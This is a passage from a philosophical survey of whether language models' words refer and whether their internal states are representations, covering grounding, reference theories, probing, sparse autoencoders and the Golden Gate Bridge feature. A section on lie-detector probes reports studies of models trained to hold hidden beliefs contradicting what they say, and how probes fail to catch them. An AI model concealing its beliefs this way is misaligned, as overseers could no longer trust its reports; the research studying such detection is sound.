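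These results count against the view that a system must have learned about objects by handling them to understand them. Five practice attempts can't have taught Astra what a piano or an abacus is, or how to add. Most of that knowledge came from text and images that people had produced, and it was good enough to guide a body the model had never used. Defenders of the criterion can reply that the model understands pianos only once it has a robot to play them with, because only then can it act on them and see the result. But the model answers questions about pianos with the same weights when no robot is connected. Defenders would therefore have to say that it gains this understanding when the robot is connected and loses it when the robot is disconnected, even if its answers stay the same.

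## Whether words can be about the world without a body

A language model gives the same answers about pianos whether or not it has a robot to control, but perhaps the answers aren't about pianos in either case. People read the sentence "Ripe strawberries are red" as being about strawberries even when a model trained only on text produces it. They may be supplying that meaning themselves, as they do when they see faces in clouds. The word "strawberries" refers to strawberries only if it picks out the fruit regardless of how anybody reads it.

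Harnad thought that words ultimately get their connection to the world from the senses. On other accounts of meaning, this connection comes from a word's history, a concept's relations to other concepts, or the function that selection has given an internal state, and none of these obviously requires a body. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

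### Borrowed names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. According to that sentence, Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, though Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

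Cases like this persuaded many philosophers that a speaker's beliefs don't settle what a name refers to. Kripke suggested in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that somebody first names a thing and other people then pick up the name from one another. Luke refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. Common nouns can work the same way. Most people think strawberries are berries, and botanists say they aren't, but the people who get this wrong are still talking about strawberries.

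Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment (1975) separates reference from belief even more sharply. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids the two populations have been talking about.

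Bender and Koller argued that a model that receives only the form of language can't learn what the forms are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in a training text are not bare forms, because they have a history of use. Many of the people who wrote "strawberry" had eaten strawberries, and the rest got the word from others who had. This history can give the word its reference even if the model has no access to that history. The reply doesn't show that a model can *learn* what "strawberry" refers to, but Luke can refer to Peano even though he knows little about him and would get the history of the name wrong. On this view, the model's word refers to strawberries if the model belongs to the community of people who use the word.

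Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it belongs. They point out that models use words in mostly ordinary ways, and they describe a man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he somehow learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to repeat Luke's claim, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and that may be why we so readily count him as a speaker.

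### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke held that a name keeps its reference when passed on only if the person who picks it up intends to use it for the same thing as whoever she got it from. Someone who names her cat Strawberry has no such intention, so her use of the word doesn't refer to the fruit. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen. A speaker can intend to refer to whoever other people call "Peano" while knowing almost nothing about him. So even if reference requires very little knowledge, it may still require an intention, and the paper argues that language models can't plausibly have the right kind.

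Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention needed to refer to something, if any is needed, could be very slight. Small children refer to strawberries without thinking about reference or about the community whose words they use, so an implicit intention to use words as other people do must be enough. Ants that happen to trace a word in the sand lack even that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it.

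Millière and Buckner describe several attempts by other philosophers to do without the intention. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose. Kripke's requirement was meant to keep later use of a word in line with earlier use, and training does this directly by adjusting the weights whenever the model's predictions depart from what people wrote. This explains well why "strawberry" doesn't drift towards meaning something else, but it assumes that the intention mattered only because it kept usage stable. Someone who thinks that intending is part of what makes a noise a word will object that matching our usage doesn't explain why the model's words mean anything.

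Jessica Pepp argues that reference doesn't require intention at all. People sometimes refer to someone without intending to, as when a name slips out, and young children use words competently before they could have intentions about whose usage to follow. She concludes that mechanically repeating a word can pass on its reference. If she is right, models can refer easily, but so can tape recorders, so learning that a system's words refer tells us very little about the system.

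Emma Borg holds that a model's sentence has the meaning it has in English, because the community of English speakers determines what its words mean. She thinks the model itself lacks the "original intentionality" needed for agency or conscious understanding. On her view, "Ripe strawberries are red" means that ripe strawberries are red even when a model produces it, but it doesn't follow that the model means anything by it.

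### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, also distinguish between words referring to something and a speaker referring to it. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the copies are still about Shakespeare, because their words derive from those of a biographer who meant something by them.

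Language models do more than copy text, since they often write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald examine such sentences by considering simpler machines. One picks single words at random from a large body of text and copies them out. Each word still refers, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string is no more a sentence than sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of one, because only luck brought the words together. Another machine takes a real sentence and swaps the name in it for another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the machine has kept the structure of a sentence that a person wrote.

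A grammatical sentence can still be meaningless, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence about strawberries can therefore take both its words and the way they are combined from people.

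It is harder to compare a model to a library when the model makes up a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote against the French monarchy, took part in the Terror and died in the reaction that followed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Their other example, in which a model names parts of a picture it has just made, is even harder to explain. If a model draws a strawberry out of dots and slashes and calls the lowest seed Odo, nobody could have named that seed earlier, because it didn't exist.

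Perhaps some person's intention supplies the missing reference. A thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature, even readings nobody has thought of, and a model's developers might have an equally general intention about its words. But then a network built as a chatbot would refer, while an identical network built to score sentences would not. The user might intend a name the model coins to stand for whatever the text describes, but a randomly generated prompt could contain the same request by chance, and the model's answer would seem to refer just as well. The people who rated answers during training are an unlikely source, because models without that training can probably coin names too. Lederman and Mahowald find readers' intentions the most promising, but a reader can make equally good sense of marks left by the wind.

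Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider whether the model has intentions of its own. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour simply and predicts what it would do in other circumstances. Gravity explains a falling apple better than a desire to reach the ground does, but a desire for coffee explains a trip to a café much more simply than cell biology could. Similarly, the hypothesis that the model intends "Odo" to stand for the lowest seed predicts how it will answer further questions about Odo. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions.

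This evidence depends on interpretationism, and Block's table of conversations is a serious objection to that view. The table could produce an hour of conversation about Odo, and we could predict its replies very well by attributing intentions to it. Pepp suggests, more modestly, that models might have a primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions about it. Researchers could at least look for such a capacity inside the model.

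### A place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning depends much less on reference than critics of language models assume. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists. Its meaning seems to come from its connections with other concepts, such as energy and friction. This is the idea behind conceptual role semantics, which holds that a concept's meaning is the role it plays in a system of concepts. On this view, the concept of a strawberry is a state that leads a thinker to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is a strawberry", and "they'll be sour" from "they aren't ripe".

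Text is full of evidence about such connections, because the people who wrote it were using them. Piantadosi and Hill add that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell which concepts it has, because its architecture, training text and training objective don't reveal this. This view fits well with the internal criterion and with the idea that understanding something is largely a matter of grasping connections. It also explains what Luke lacks, since he can refer to Peano but has hardly any concept of him.

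If a concept's meaning is its entire role, any change to the role changes the meaning. A man who learns that strawberries aren't berries would no longer mean the same thing by "strawberry", or by "berry", or perhaps by "jam". He and the botanist who corrected him couldn't have been disagreeing, since they would have been using different concepts. Philosophers call this consequence radical holism. Defenders of this view can reply that two roles need only be similar, or that only some connections count, but they then have to say how similar, or which ones. Those questions are in dispute when we compare people with language models. The models that listed associations for abstract nouns had many of the same connections as people, but what they produced unprompted was quite different.

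A theory of meaning should also explain why the truth of "Ripe strawberries are red" depends on strawberries and not on something else. This is difficult if meaning comes from a concept's connections, because those lead only to other concepts. People on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences about "water", yet their sentences are true of different liquids. One could combine the two accounts by letting a word's history settle what it refers to and its role supply the rest of its meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a related approach, proposing that people's use of words to refer has left patterns in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

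Block, who defended conceptual role semantics in 1986, connected concepts with the world differently, by counting a thinker's sensory inputs and behavioural outputs as part of a concept's role. A text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Block also asked whether a concept's role is its meaning or only helps to determine it.

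Millière and Buckner also question whether the connections in a language model are of the right kind. "Strawberries" often appears near "cream", but if something is a strawberry, nothing follows about cream. It does follow that the thing is a fruit, and denying this would be a mistake. Models can learn more than loose associations. William Merrill and colleagues found that they can learn which sentences entail which others from patterns in text. But something has to make breaking one of these connections a mistake and not just an unusual string of words, and the connections alone don't seem to provide that standard.

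### What selection can add

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the most widely held theory, this is because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why animals have hearts today. An internal state can get a function in a similar way. Some cells in the brain's visual system have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. If one fires when there is no edge, that is an error.

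In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière use this theory to explain how a list of numbers inside a model could be about strawberries without depending on a human interpreter. The list must carry information about strawberries, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first requirement is easy to meet, because strawberries affect what people write about them, and that writing affects the model. This link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

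The requirement about function is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people choose between answers. Suppose people are shown two answers, one that strawberries grow on low plants and one that they grow on trees, and they prefer the true one. Training then strengthens the internal states that helped to produce it, and those states helped because they carried information about strawberries. After enough comparisons, carrying that information becomes the states' function. If one of these states later contributes to a false answer about strawberries, the state is wrong about the fruit, just as the brain cell was wrong about the edge.

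The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive without this procedure, so it would be odd if something so marginal decided whether their states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate matters, since some quite simple animals have internal states that are about the world, and a system could produce impressive text without such states.

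I find it more worrying that people can reward only what *seems* true to them. If they all believe that strawberries are berries in the botanical sense, training will strengthen whatever leads the model to agree. Perhaps, then, the model's states have the function of tracking what people believe about strawberries, or like to hear about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back in 2026 on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, allow that a model's states may be about things that don't match human concepts, because the states track whatever mattered for prediction or reward. So a state could be about something in the world that isn't exactly what we call strawberries.

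Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next token is the wrong sort of task to give a model's states a function concerned with the world. In a fairy tale where strawberries are blue, for example, the best prediction is "blue", and training rewards it just as it rewards "red" in a gardening book. Butlin was more willing to say that a chatbot's words could refer, so his view is closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière's than it may seem.

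They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining is sometimes enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. That could give some of its states the function of tracking the situation. But they claim this only for limited domains, such as records of board games, where strict rules determine which moves can come next. Writing about strawberries includes recipes, advertisements and jokes, and follows no such rules, so Butlin's doubt seems justified for most of what a model learns in pretraining.

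Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on history has a strange consequence for a network that nobody has trained but that happens to start with exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot. It would give the same answers about strawberries, but they hold that its states wouldn't be about strawberries, or anything else, until further training gave them a function. A researcher who examined only the two networks' weights and activations couldn't tell which one's words were about strawberries, so on this account the internal criterion can't establish reference unless the system's history is also considered.

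### Cameras and robots

If reference depends on what training selected for, a camera or a body may add nothing to it. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to things in the world, because training rewarded it only for matching. Their doubt seems a little too strong, because captions that mention strawberries usually accompany pictures of strawberries. A state that responded to strawberries would therefore help with matching, much as it would help a chatbot give answers that people prefer.

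In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction such as "Bring me a strawberry" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so attaching the robot gives the model's states no new function. But a model with no camera or body can get the right kind of history from training on people's preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

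A body can still make a difference if the system learns from using it. Developers now train some robot models on images, instructions and movements together, and the training strengthens states that lead to successful actions. If a state helps a gripper pick strawberries without crushing them, its success depends on the strawberries, not on whether somebody liked an answer. This avoids the worry that people reward what only seems true. The embodied criterion is therefore right that action can connect a system to the world especially well, even if it isn't the only way to do so.

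### Solving the problem or going around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents systems as objects with arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. Slightly simplified, the routes are:

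Reading: question → human writing → claims about the world

Asking a model: question → prompt → trained model → output → claims about the world

People also have an arrow for experience, which goes straight to the world, and the model doesn't. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed reader could draw from reliable writing, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that the person takes from the model's output. The answer is sound if

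P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that everything in it is also something the reader could have concluded. The claim that strawberries grow on trees would fall outside P_human(h), and Floridi and his colleagues would call it a hallucination. They think that a model can give sound answers about strawberries because people have already connected the writing it learned from with the world, and that the model has no such connection of its own.

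The diagram sets out this position clearly but gives it little independent support. The arrow from the model's output to claims about the world stands for the user's interpretation, so the diagram already assumes that the model's words depend on a reader for their meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object that the dependence of a model's states on human writing explains how they came to have meaning, and doesn't show that they have none. What most people know about uranium also comes from others, and we don't say that they have merely circumvented the problem of thinking about it. But those people have direct experience of many other things, while a text-only model depends on human writing for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial.

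### Referring to elms

In another of Putnam's examples, a speaker can't tell an elm from a beech and believes the same things about both. Her word "elm" still refers to elms, because she uses it for whichever tree the experts call an elm. If she points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. If she asks whether the elms in the park are healthy, her question is about elms, even though she doesn't understand elms.

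People who argue that a machine's words can refer to things generally don't claim that this amounts to understanding. Lederman and Mahowald say that photocopiers produce meaningful words and understand nothing, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar remark about the brain cells that detect edges. So even if a language model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries, the model may know as little about them as the speaker knows about elms. A tree surgeon uses "elm" for the same trees that she does, but he can also work out from yellow leaves in June that a fungus is blocking a tree's water supply, and say which nearby trees are likely to catch it.

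## When an internal state counts as a representation

On the internal criterion, the tree surgeon's understanding of elms is whatever inside him connects yellow leaves with a fungus. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the fullest version of this criterion for language models. It divides understanding into three tiers, each of which depends on a different kind of structure inside the model.

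Conceptual understanding is the lowest tier. A model has it for elms if "elm", the French "orme" and a description of the tree all activate the same feature, which is a direction in the model's activations. The next tier is understanding the state of the world, which requires the model to link features into facts, such as that the elm in the park has yellow leaves, and revise them as the situation changes. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which the model uses a compact circuit to compute facts from a rule instead of relying on a store of separate facts.

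A model can reach the top tier of understanding for one target and miss the lowest for another, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that it may also use much cruder methods. But even the lowest tier requires the model to represent its target, for example with a direction in its activations that stands for elms. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which makes this requirement trivially easy to meet, but philosophers use the word more strictly.

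### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and worked out how to test them on a network. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets all three:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to do its task.
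- Error: the pattern can be wrong about the property.

An elm's rings carry information about which years were wet, but the tree doesn't use it, so the rings don't represent rainfall to the tree. A network may likewise contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

The error condition is less obvious. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, we need to know what the state is supposed to detect. Selection can settle this, as it does for the brain cells that detect edges.

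### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose that one layer of a tiny network has just two neurons, so that its activation for any sentence is a pair of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂). To find out whether the layer registers that a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers run many sentences through the network, record each activation and label it with the right answer. They then train a linear probe, which computes

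score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and predicts "plural" when the score is above zero. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the network alone. Say it arrives at w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

| Sentence so far | Activation | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | (3, 1) | 2×3 − 1 − 1 = 4 | plural |
| The key to the cabinets | (0, 2) | 2×0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | singular |

If the probe also does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about number. Researchers prefer simple probes, because a complicated one might itself compute number from other information in the activations.

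The probe can't show whether the rest of the network uses this information. For that, researchers change the activation and let the later layers run on the altered numbers. Subtracting 1.4 times w from the activation for "The keys to the cabinet" gives

(3, 1) − 1.4 × (2, −1) = (0.2, 2.4)

for which the score is 0.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −3, the same as for the singular sentence. If the later layers use this direction as the probe does, the network will now continue with "is" where it previously continued with "are". If they ignore it, the verb will stay the same.

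The change should also leave other information intact. Suppose the two neurons also carry information about tense, which a second probe finds by computing x₁ + 2x₂. That sum is 5 both before the change (3 + 2) and after it (0.2 + 4.8), so a change in the tense information can't explain the altered verb. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and nobody can check every property it might carry. Harding recommends checking the ones that could plausibly matter, with several probes for each, and comparing the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

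### The whole test on grammatical number

Harding uses grammatical number to show how the conditions work together, as do Millière and Buckner. After a probe finds the information, researchers erase it. In the toy network, subtracting 0.8 times w from (3, 1) gives (1.4, 1.8), where the score is zero, so the probe can't distinguish singular from plural.

A model that has read "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model was relying on information about the subject's number, erasing that information should bring the two close to 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its predictions might well get worse, but it would still be choosing singular verbs, and the intervention would have damaged something else. Harding therefore requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Karim Lasri and colleagues carried out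 this part of the test in 2022 and found that erasing information about number from a real model's activations made it worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

To test for error, researchers need a case that the model gets wrong. Suppose it continues "The man with the children" with "are", and they apply the probe to the activation. If the probe classifies the activation as singular, the mistake must have arisen somewhere else. If the probe classifies it as plural, the model may have encoded "man" as plural, perhaps because of the nearby "children". The researchers then shift the activation to the singular side, changing as little else as possible. If the model now writes "is", that is good evidence that a wrong internal state caused the wrong verb.

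Millière and Buckner offer this last step as an illustration and don't report an experiment. Anyone who tried it would have to keep the correction small, because a large enough correction towards the singular might produce "is" no matter what caused the mistake.

The test also assumes that "are" was a mistake. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, objects that a state has to be wrong by the system's own standard, and that a language model which predicts the next token well is not wrong by that standard. People sometimes write "the man with the children are", and a model that predicts their slip has done what its pretraining rewarded. Harding avoids the problem by having the researcher specify the task and counting errors relative to that task. This is enough to explain why a model fails at grammar, but anyone who thinks a mind's mistakes must be mistakes whatever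 task an observer chooses will have to appeal to the model's training history instead.

### Many features in few neurons

A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons. Even 10,000 directions seems far too few for all the people, places, properties and turns of phrase that a language model deals with. The leading explanation for how a model represents them all is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

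Three features can share two neurons if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products measures how strongly that feature is present. When only A is active, the activation is (1, 0), and the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Networks commonly set negative values to zero, which removes these false readings. When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the results are about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. Both active features are still detectable, but their readings are weaker. When all three are active, their directions add up to (0, 0), so none of them can be detected.

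Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is usually true of text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower seldom mentions quantum physics. Large layers also have much more room than the example suggests. If someone picked 100,000 directions at random in a layer of 10,000 neurons, every pair would very probably be within four degrees of a right angle. But superposition makes networks harder to study, because researchers can't learn much from looking at one neuron when it takes part in hundreds of unrelated features.

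Sparse autoencoders are a tool for pulling the features apart. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large number of texts and train a second, separate network on them. This network has many more units than the layer has neurons, and each unit has its own direction. Given an activation x, it assigns a strength f to each unit and adds up the directions in those proportions to produce a copy, x̂. Training lowers

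loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the first term measures how far the copy is from the original, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, which are never negative. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could simply pass the activation through. With it, the cheapest solution is to describe each activation using only a few units. An ideal autoencoder for the example above would have three units, and would describe (0.5, 0.87) as A plus B. Finally, researchers look at the texts that activate each unit most strongly and try to say what those texts have in common.

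### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's chatbots, and found millions of features. One became active for the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", references to the bridge in several languages, and photographs of it.

A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues checked that the feature they had found was specific to it. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated the feature weakly at most, and it reached its highest values only when the input involved the Golden Gate.

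They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before this change, the model had answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none. Now it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour and its towers. It also steered conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature plays a causal role in the model's processing and is not a mere by-product. There is strong evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge, but the evidence that the model uses this information is a little weaker than the striking result suggests, because the feature never takes such values in ordinary operation. A surgeon who makes a patient's arm jerk by stimulating the brain with a strong current learns that the spot is connected to the arm, but not what it does when the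 patient reaches for a cup. A more informative test would hold the feature at zero, ask the model what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called, and check whether it could still answer questions about other bridges.

Many of the other features were more abstract. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Tarng and colleagues (2025) later found a feature for eyes that was active for the word in several languages, for the colon in the text face ":)" and for lines of code that draw eyes on a screen. Each of these features is what the conceptual tier requires, a single state that brings together very different signs of the same thing.

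### Probes that find something other than truth

One might expect a model that represents facts to have some way of marking claims as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to detect such a marker, using thousands of simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on subjects they hadn't been trained on, which suggested that they had found a general marker of truth.

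Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a model with 33 billion weights. At the three layers they examined, the probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. When they negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. Retraining the probes on the original science statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only between 53% and 60%.

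A probe that does worse than chance has evidently picked up on something other than truth. It might be detecting how well the words fit together, since "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" still go together in the false sentence "The Earth does not orbit the sun".

The failure discredits those probes but doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth, and later researchers have built better probes. According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets in response to the criticism and used interventions to check that the model relied on what their probes found. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) separated simple true statements from simple false ones with 94% accuracy.

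Negation isn't the only thing that can mislead a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who holds that the sun goes round the earth. In the harder version of the test, the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction. A score of 1 meant that the probe ranked every true answer above every false one, and 0.5 was chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe fell from 0.90 in the easier version to 0.33 in the harder one.

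Another of their tests helps explain the problem. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answer that followed the instruction higher. In the probes' training data, most true answers had also followed instructions.

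Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on both versions of the role-play test and a perfect 1 on the test with the brackets. This is a real improvement, though they had designed the training data to remove that confusion. On a different model, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions but only 0.17 on the harder role-play test, so there must be other confusions that nobody has identified.

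In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The detectors that used activations did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The paper concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### What a belief would have to be like

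Better training data may not be enough, because true statements always have other things in common, such as being easy to confirm online. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore ask for more than accuracy. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them the more useful it is to think of the state as a belief:

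- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it changes when a sentence is negated and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should come out alike.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding the state works for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model relies on the state in deciding what to write.

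They illustrate use with a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing that claim as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

Whether a model represents a fact about the world is harder to test than whether it represents grammatical number. A plural subject calls for a plural verb, but the fact that umbrellas keep people dry doesn't call for any particular output. A model trying to keep somebody dry would recommend an umbrella, and a model trying to get them wet would need the same belief to advise against one.

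The evidence is mixed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested whether moving a model's state for a premise along a "truth direction" also moved its state for a conclusion. The results suggest that these directions play a causal part in inference, which is evidence of use. But irrelevant sentences often shifted the probes' readings too, which is evidence against coherence. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities, which is evidence against uniformity.

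Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for us to read, and better tools could make it look more uniform. Since the internal criterion doesn't require beliefs, the failed probes give more reason to doubt that we can detect when models lie than to doubt that a model understands some particular thing. They also show that a high probe score proves little by itself.

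### Features that split or aren't there

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they avoid the particular way a probe can pick up obedience instead of truth, but they have other problems. When researchers give the autoencoder more units, one feature often splits into several. A unit for bridges might become separate units for suspension bridges, railway bridges and bridges in films, and the method doesn't determine which division matches the model's own representation. A specific unit can also absorb part of a general one, so that the unit for bridges doesn't activate when the Golden Gate is mentioned because another unit already covers it.

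Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only if a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells or the channels in cell membranes, depending on what they want to explain, and don't treat any one of these levels as the body's true parts. By the same reasoning, the coarse unit for bridges might be right for explaining why a model changed the subject to engineering, and the finer ones for explaining which bridge it named.

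That is a good answer to splitting, but it doesn't help with units that correspond to nothing the network uses. An autoencoder breaks any input into a sum of a few parts, whether or not the network uses those parts. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that units from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, seemed about as interpretable as units from a trained model. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a unit. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the unit, as they do with a direction found by a probe. Beckmann and Queloz note that the method's reliability is still disputed, even though fixes for several of these faults have appeared.

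### Jet streams in a climate model

Even a feature that passes every test may seem to fall short of understanding. Hardly anyone would say that a climate model understands jet streams, for example, though they form in its simulations. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Bands of fast wind form high in the simulated atmosphere, roughly where the real ones are, although nobody writes them into the program.

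Beckmann and Queloz consider the closely related worry that any system that predicts a complicated process well will contain quantities that vary with the real ones, so finding one that varies with the Golden Gate Bridge is unsurprising. They answer that a representation must also play a causal role in the system's success. But the simulated jet stream plays such a role too. It steers the simulated storms, and removing it would make the forecast worse in the way a meteorologist would expect. It can even be wrong, by running too far north, because the model's builders meant it to match the real atmosphere.

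One could reply that no part of the climate program uses the jet stream as such, because each box responds only to its neighbours. The jet stream is a pattern we notice in the result. In Claude, by contrast, later layers respond to the bridge feature itself. This difference is less sharp than it sounds, since those layers also only multiply and add the numbers they receive, and "the bridge feature" is our name for a pattern in those numbers.

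A more promising test is how many different things a system can do with the state. The climate model uses its jet stream only to compute more weather. The bridge feature responds to a photograph, a nickname or a sentence in another language, and it can affect an answer about engineering, a holiday plan or a poem. This is much closer to what we expect of someone who has a concept, though the difference is one of degree. The climate model is still ahead in one respect, because it contains the physics that makes jet streams form, so changing the temperature at the poles changes the wind. If a language model is asked what a warmer Arctic would do to flights from London to New York, it can give a sensible answer by working through how temperature drives the wind or by repeating what someone once wrote. Finding a feature for jet streams inside the model wouldn't show which it had done.

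## Whether networks build models of a domain

A meteorologist can work out what a warmer Arctic would do to the jet stream because she has a mental representation in which temperature and wind affect each other roughly as they do in the atmosphere. Cognitive scientists call this kind of representation a world model. The "world" can be as small as a board game or the streets of one city.

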